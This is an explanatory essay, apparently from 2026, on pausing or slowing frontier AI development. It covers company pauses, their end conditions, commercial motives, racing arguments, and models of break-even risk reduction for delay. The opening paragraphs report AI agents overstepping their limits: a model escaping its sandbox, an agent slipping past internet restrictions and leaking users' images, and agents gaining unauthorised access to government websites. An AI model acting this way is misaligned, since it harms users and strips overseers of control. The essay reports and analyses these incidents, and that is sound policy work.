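OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026, each time after something went wrong. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test AI. The pause in training GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship, lasted a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it put new guardrails in place. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

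Later that month the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports TechCrunch's account of the causes in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). An agent in training had found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites. At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

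On 30 November OpenAI cited the September pause as proof that it takes safety seriously, and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. At the start of December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, according to the Turkish site Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Without knowing whether or when it ended, nobody outside the company can judge how large that disadvantage was.

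Stopping after an incident is sensible, and researchers learned a great deal from the summer's incidents. But as a general policy, stopping afterward works only for accidents that people notice and survive. Anyone who fears that the first serious failure could kill everyone needs a trigger that comes before it. The policy essay that OpenAI published the same day proposes one, which would require companies to show that their safeguards were sufficient before they passed each capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) adds that the first threshold would mainly test whether people can still monitor the models.

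OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. The proposal also names nobody to enforce it.

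Altman has described two ways AI could go very badly. Humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could end up with a single person or company. Slowing development may help with the first danger but does little about the second unless someone also limits what the leading company can do with its models.

### Who decides when to stop and when to resume

Until February, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is defensible if the goal is to make the world safer rather than to keep the company blameless, since a pause by one company may not delay AI development at all. But the new promise mostly applies when Anthropic would give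 up little by stopping, so the public no longer has the old promise's protection when stopping would hurt the company most.

In November, Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a different condition, because it depends on whether safe AI is possible at all. Under it, Anthropic could believe that safe AI is possible, know that its own safeguards were not yet good enough, and still continue because a rival was close.

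The table lists the conditions that the companies and Amodei attached to each slowdown. The condition for OpenAI's September pause comes from Associated Press reports.

| Decision or proposal | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Just over two weeks, longer for the largest training run | New safeguards in place |
| Amodei's September proposal | "An extra year or two" | Adequate safety work, with confirmation from outside evaluators |
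| OpenAI's September pause | Not announced | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with safety and security in January |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each new frontier model | The date |
| OpenAI's threshold proposal | Open | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

In every slowdown so far, the company that loses money by waiting has also decided when it has waited long enough. To address this, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI made the same commitment within hours. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The law he proposes would take the final decision away from the companies.

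### Where commercial interest fits

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News. Some people had already read the September essay as marketing for the sale. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto mentions this reading but prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value.

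Other commercial motives explain the proposals better than publicity does. A shared limit on the pace of development protects whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. OpenAI argues that without shared standards, cautious companies would fall behind, and every cautious company would welcome that protection whatever its motives. Restrictions on distillation would also make it harder for cheaper competitors to imitate Claude.

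But a company's place in the race doesn't reliably predict its leader's opinion. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, although Alberto thinks their companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is also behind, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He too has a commercial reason for his view, since Meta needs room to catch up.

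According to The Straits Times, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which presumably also cost it sales just after its share listing. But Amodei recommended that everyone wait 60 to 90 days and adopted a 14-day wait for his own company. Anthropic describes the shorter wait as a first, small-scale test of the idea, which would explain the gap, but so would a fear of falling behind.

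The July letter is hard to reconcile with the same companies' campaign for openness in AI only days earlier, as The Next Web notes. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw it after release, so each release makes it harder to pace development later. Willison observed that Anthropic did not sign the earlier appeal. Anthropic instead published its own position, warning that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's, but denying that it had ever wanted a ban on open weights.

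### Those who refuse, and those who want a ban

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and adding that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Zuckerberg wrote in August of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote both men as evidence that Americans increasingly see AI as a race.

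Trump has nevertheless accepted some safeguards. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee on each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and does not set a pace for AI development. A few days earlier, after a summit with Xi Jinping, the White House had announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments. Both measures are consistent with the goal of winning the AI race while avoiding accidents.

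Other American politicians want to go further than the companies. In a letter dated 4 September and published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the companies to work together until alignment and safety had made progress. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar's stated goal is human control. Because the ban would be permanent, it is stricter than the conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence.

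### What a national lead is supposed to secure

The best-known argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author of the growth model discussed earlier. In June 2024, he feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, so he wanted the United States to reach it before China. He also argued that a large lead would help with safety, because the leading country could "cash in" part of it by spending the time on alignment during the most dangerous months. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

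The argument is stronger than Trump's slogan suggests. If the United States is a year ahead of China, it can pause for almost a year just before building superintelligence and still get there first. A one-month lead allows a pause of less than a month. If the United States stops today and China does not, careful developers will later be imitating less careful ones. Someone who cares only about survival could therefore favour speed now, provided they believe the United States is more cautious than China and will use its lead for safety.

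Rendall and colleagues raise several objections to this argument. The United States might lose the race, or Chinese spies might steal its lead. China might start a war rather than accept permanent inferiority, just as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would make an existing conflict more dangerous. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home. Finally, the leading country might not use its lead to improve safety. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment.

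They concede that war is far from certain, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and either country would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. They warn most strongly about the race itself, which diverts time and staff from safety, increases secrecy and rewards whoever takes the most risks. If superintelligence then escapes human control, it will not matter who built it.

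They also doubt that China is racing. It has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and its public statements do not suggest a rush to superintelligence. The American government has also been inconsistent, loosening its export controls and allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But they admit that their evidence about China comes largely from public behaviour. A defender of racing can also argue that a rival could overtake a leader that stopped for several years, even if the rival had no wish to race.

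### When the same goal favours limits

If both countries reach superintelligence a year later than planned, the gap between them stays the same. National advantage is therefore a reason for speed only when the rival will not slow down too. This is why Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei said no, he would have to justify his answer by the benefits of AI or his confidence in safety rather than competition with China.

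The value of slowing down depends heavily on what a government thinks of its rival. Suppose the government has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and there is a 10% risk that humanity loses control whoever wins. Slowing down would cut that risk to 8%. The government's chance of being first would fall to 70% if it slowed down alone, but stay at 80% if both sides did. The table gives the expected value of each choice, where 100 is a safe victory for the government and 0 is a loss of control.

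| Value of a safe victory for the rival | Both race | Slow down alone | Both slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 64 | 74 |
| 50 | 81 | 78 | 83 |
| 90 | 88 | 89 | 90 |

Slowing down together is the best choice in every row. Slowing down alone is better than racing only when the rival's victory is worth at least about 79, so a government that regards Chinese superintelligence as almost as bad as extinction will not slow down alone for a two-point cut in risk.

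Such a government also has to worry about cheating. Suppose that if the rival secretly carried on, the risk would return to 10% and the government's chance of being first would fall to 40%. In the top row, the government should then refuse the agreement if it put the chance of cheating above about 4%. But if slowing down cut the risk from 30% to 10%, it should accept the agreement even if the chance of cheating was as high as 36%. Both better inspections and stronger evidence of danger can therefore lead a supporter of racing to favor limits without a change in goal. The tools the signatories of the July letter asked for would mainly provide the better inspections.

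The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. Amodei's support for tighter chip controls makes the accusation easy to believe in Beijing. But those controls could also give China a reason to negotiate if it expected to lose an unrestricted race.

Rendall and colleagues are not confident that a moratorium would last, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in safety research, which countries can share without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The parallel is imperfect because these devices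 do not make a weapon more powerful, whereas a method that makes an AI follow instructions also makes it more useful to a hostile government.

Lifland would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. China's pace would then in effect set America's minimum speed, even though Lifland's primary goal is to prevent dangerous AI rather than to win.

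## One year of delay judged by each goal

Suppose a government can launch superintelligence today at a 20% risk of catastrophe, or launch it exactly one year from now. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk enough. The smallest reduction that justifies waiting is the break-even risk reduction, and it depends on the goal.

The figures in the table are calculated from each model's assumptions. "None" means waiting is better even if the risk does not fall at all. The definition of disaster varies slightly between models, from the death of everyone to the loss of most of the future's value, so using 20% for all of them is a simplification.

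| Goal | Assumptions | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run value | Humanity is otherwise safe for a billion years | 0.00000008 |
| A civilisation continued by AI | The same billion years; AI successors achieve half the value humans would | 0.00000018 |
| Survival | Other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.08 |
| Material welfare | AI brings 10% growth; curvature of 2 | None |
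| Material welfare and longer lives | The same, and AI halves mortality | 0.26 |
| Lives of people now alive | One person in 40 dies during the year | 1.93 |
| Lives of people now alive | 62 million of eight billion die during the year | 0.55 |
| Flourishing | Delay lowers it from 10% to 9.9% of the best future | 0.81 |
| Flourishing | Delay raises it from 10% to 10.1% | None |
| National advantage | The country slows down alone, its chance of being first falls from 80% to 70%, and a rival's victory is worth nothing | 11.4 |
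| A good human future without superintelligence | – | None |
| Public consent | – | No figure |

If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as Binder assumes, a one-year delay cuts the risk from 20% to 18%. That reduction of two percentage points is enough to justify the delay under every goal with a numerical threshold except national advantage. It barely meets the threshold in Bostrom's basic model, which is 1.95 points when calculated over the full year rather than its first moments.

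If research during a year's delay removes only a hundredth of the risk, the risk falls by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who puts survival first would still wait, but someone who counts only people now alive would launch, and so would Jones's planner if AI halved mortality. The choice between these goals therefore matters most to people who expect a year's delay to cut the risk by between 0.1 and 2 points.

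Whether a year of delay meets a threshold can depend on when it happens. With the burst of safety progress that Bostrom uses as an illustration, a delay in the first year after AGI exists would cut a 20% risk by 8.6 percentage points. A year of delay before AGI would cut it by one point, at his slower rate of 5% a year.

The thresholds also apply to policies that governments may adopt for other reasons but that would probably slow AI slightly. Bostrom mentions chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres, and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers. In his basic model, a tax that postponed the launch by a month would need to cut the risk by about 0.16 percentage points to justify the delay.

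### Twenty-four million times apart

Bostrom's 2026 threshold is about 24 million times his 2003 threshold, although the two calculations are nearly the same. In each, the break-even cut is roughly the chance of a successful launch, which is 80% in both cases, multiplied by the share of the benefits lost by waiting a year. In the 2003 argument, that share is a billionth. In the 2026 model, it is one in 40, because one person in 40 dies during the year and loses everything the launch would have brought. Multiplying by 80% gives two percentage points, which the value of the extra year of ordinary life reduces to 1.93.

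The two figures differ because people born later can replace those who die before the launch on an impersonal view, but not on a person-affecting one. On the impersonal view, the future as a whole therefore loses almost nothing from those deaths.

More realistic assumptions bring the two goals' thresholds much closer together. Replacing the model's death rate with the actual number of deaths in a year lowers the person-affecting threshold to 0.55 points. If humanity also faces a 0.1% yearly extinction risk apart from AI, the figure Binder uses in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the threshold for someone who cares about the long-run future rises a millionfold, to 0.08 points. The two thresholds then differ by a factor of only about seven. The 0.1% is an assumption, but a government that accepted it would find the two moral views much easier to reconcile than Bostrom's two papers suggest.

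### Goals without an exchange rate

The 0.08 points for survival come from weighing one extinction risk against another. They don't measure how much medicine or wealth would make up for a lower chance of survival. For someone who puts survival strictly first, no amount would, because that person compares options by the chance of survival and considers anything else only to break a tie.

Even this person could reject a delay that, like a badly run halt, made some other disaster more likely. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name misuse by malicious people, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in as sources of catastrophic risk alongside loss of control over AI. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not Matthew Barnett.)

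If survival strictly outranks the other goals, those goals would almost never affect the decision, because two options hardly ever offer exactly the same chance of survival. Cutting the risk by one part in a trillion would justify letting 62 million people die. Most people who say that survival comes first probably mean something looser, for example that the risk must fall below some level before other goals count. The models don't determine what that level should be.

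The goal of consent also sets no amount of risk reduction that would justify a year of delay, because people can face a lower risk without having agreed to it. A year spent asking people for permission would serve this goal even if the risk stayed the same, while a year of excellent safety research would not if the launch still went ahead without permission.

### A tenth of a percent per year

Few people hold only one of these goals. In May 2025, three well-informed people mixed them in a discussion under Grace's (2025) blog post, *Winning the power to lose*. One participant, apparently Ryan Greenblatt judging by the order of the comments, wrote that his overall trade-off was about 0.1% of existential risk per year of delay. He would accept a year's delay to remove that much risk, but not for a much smaller reduction.

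That figure depended on what else might go wrong during the wait. Greenblatt imagined that the United States was already taking strong action to make AI safe, and he estimated that each year had about a 1% chance of a shock that might disrupt this work. After such a shock, powerful AI might arrive under a worse government or with weaker safeguards. If the shock raised the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, each year of waiting would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk on average.

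If the only harm from delay were the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived, Greenblatt would lower his figure to 0.002%. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so he gives those deaths roughly 1/350 of the weight they would have in a simple count.

A reply, apparently from habryka, called 0.1% very aggressive by society's standards. He doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and guessed that society would accept something closer to 0.01%. Greenblatt said that governments seem to tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce. He also suspected that people would object more to adding 0.1% by speeding up than to leaving 0.1% in place by not slowing down. After Greenblatt explained the role of outside shocks, habryka agreed that the higher figure made sense.

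Matthew Barnett thought common sense was closer to 1%. He argued that societies care most about people now alive, since they spend vastly more on health care than on preventing extinction, run up debts and have fewer children. Greenblatt answered that by the same test people care little about ageing, since they spend hardly anything on research to stop it. Barnett replied that campaigns against smoking, obesity and air pollution are in effect efforts to slow ageing, and Greenblatt conceded that society cares substantially about longer lives for older people.

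Budgets are weak evidence because no voter has chosen between a cure for ageing and a slightly safer future for the species. Still, the three figures (0.01%, 0.1% and 1%) are all below the two percentage points by which a year of fairly productive safety research would reduce a 20% risk. Barnett opposed a delay anyway because he doubted that even a long and well-timed one would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. Greenblatt thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve it. They could narrow that disagreement by studying safety research, without settling how much a future generation matters.

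### Adding up the goals

A person who cannot decide between goals could estimate the probability that each one is right. For each option, she would multiply each goal's probability by the option's gain or loss under that goal, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose a decision-maker is 99% confident that only people now alive matter and gives the remaining 1% to the long-run goal. She expects a year of safety work to cut the risk by half a percentage point. In Bostrom's basic model, people now alive would then lose an expected total of about 160 billion years of life from the delay. Under the long-run goal, the reduction in risk is worth 0.5% of a future in which 10²³ people live at any one time for a billion years, or 5 × 10²⁹ years of life. Weighted at 1%, that gain is still about 30 quadrillion times the loss.

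So she should wait, although she is almost certain that the goal that justifies waiting is wrong. She would launch only if her confidence in that goal were below about one in three quintillion. Philosophers call it fanaticism when the goal with the largest stakes determines the choice, however implausible that goal is.

Doubts about the "time of perils" do not solve the problem. *Summary*, an outline of David Thorstad's criticism, describes that idea as less than 5,000 years of high risk followed by a risk below 1% per century. For someone who gives lasting safety only a 1% chance, the expected loss at stake is still ten million years.

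Another remedy is to put the goals on the same scale by giving guaranteed success a value of 1 under each. The break-even cut in risk is then the average of the goals' thresholds, weighted by confidence in each goal. Someone divided equally between the long-run goal and the lives of people now alive would accept a year's delay for a cut of just under one percentage point. Someone with 99% confidence in the goal of protecting people now alive would need about 1.9 points.

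This gives sensible-looking answers, but the scale is arbitrary. Supporters of the long-run goal will object that it rules out their main claim, that far more is at stake in extinction than the lives of eight billion people. The method also can't include a strict priority or a demand for consent, because neither is a number that can be averaged.

### A parliament of goals

In a moral parliament, each view holds seats according to how plausible it seems, and its delegates bargain with the others. A view gets no extra seats for having higher stakes. Delegates for the long-run view could hold 30 of 100 seats whether the future contains a trillion people or 10²³.

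Bargaining can produce better results than a vote because the delegates care about different things. Suppose a year's delay brings the same half-point cut in risk, and 62 million people die during that year, as they actually do. The delegates for people now alive would accept the delay only for a cut of at least 0.55 points, so they narrowly prefer to launch, and they would win a vote if they held a majority. The long-run delegates care intensely about the half-point cut and hardly at all about the launch date. In exchange for the delay, they could offer a large programme of vaccines, clean water and treatment for the poorest countries during that year. If it prevented about five million of the deaths, the threshold for the first group would fall to half a point, and a slightly larger programme would leave both groups better off by their own standards.

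There is no agreed way to allocate seats in the parliament, and the outcome depends on the bargaining rules. Delegates who put survival strictly first would give up everything else they want for the slightest cut in risk, so the other delegates could exploit them. Delegates for consent have little to trade, because they cannot give permission on behalf of people nobody has asked.

Even if the long-run delegates promised to ask for only one year, they could ask for another once it ended, and so on. A person who imagines this parliament to guide her own decisions might keep that promise, but a government that made such a bargain with its voters would need a law to enforce it.

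Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that a moral parliament might favour an outcome they call epsilon-magnanimity. If superintelligence made the world enormously rich, a tiny share of its resources could satisfy many values that now go unmet because they cost too much. A planner who cared only slightly about animals might permit factory farms in a poor world and ban them in a very rich one.

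This works well for dividing wealth after a successful launch. It helps much less in choosing the launch date, because nobody can carry out a hundredth of a launch on behalf of a minority view or expose only a hundredth of humanity to the risk.

### Aims that most views could share

Bostrom and colleagues take people's values as they are, without trying to decide which are right, and ask in which direction the arrival of superintelligence should move each of them. They compare the result to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point. Two people may start with very different views on economic equality, for example, but both arrows could point towards more sharing. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year, and even someone unenthusiastic about redistribution might think that worth doing.

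They arrive at twelve policy aims in four groups. The last column applies the aims to a year's delay.

| Group | Aims | A use for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Progress that is both safe and prompt; reliable safety methods; a way to stabilise the world if cooperation fails; little turbulence | Safety research, practice for emergencies, wider use of existing medical AI |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; a small share for many different values; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power | An agreement to share the gains, made before anyone knows who will lead |
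| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new ones | Research into which systems can suffer, and rules on copying them |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; the ability to decide quickly or slow development down; rules that can adapt | Training for officials, and inspections that would make a longer delay possible |

The goal of benefiting everyone rests on fairness. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. A launch would put her life at risk along with everyone else's, so she should share in the benefits if it succeeds. The same reasoning applies to delay. If her grandfather dies during a year of delay meant to protect others, he has borne a loss for their sake, and a fair policy would at least have given him the best treatment then available.

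However, the aims do not resolve the main conflict over whether to wait. "Expeditious progress" combines two goals, that humanity should eventually reach safe superintelligence and that it should do so soon enough for people now alive to benefit. Bostrom and colleagues say that how much each goal matters depends on a person's values. For someone who expects a year's delay to cut the risk by 0.2 points, the first goal is a reason to wait and the second is a reason to launch.

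The aims are more useful for preparation, which people with very different goals can support, as the July letter showed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that their reasons for restraint can include bioweapons, mass unemployment or concentrated power as well as misaligned AI. But preparation alone doesn't postpone a launch. If development continues while the sides look for a policy they can all accept, those who want to launch early get their way without persuading anyone.

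Some preparations also have a deadline. Bostrom and colleagues warn that AI may become able to persuade almost any person or group of almost anything. A government that wants the public's permission should ask for it before then, or give people their own capable AI advisers.
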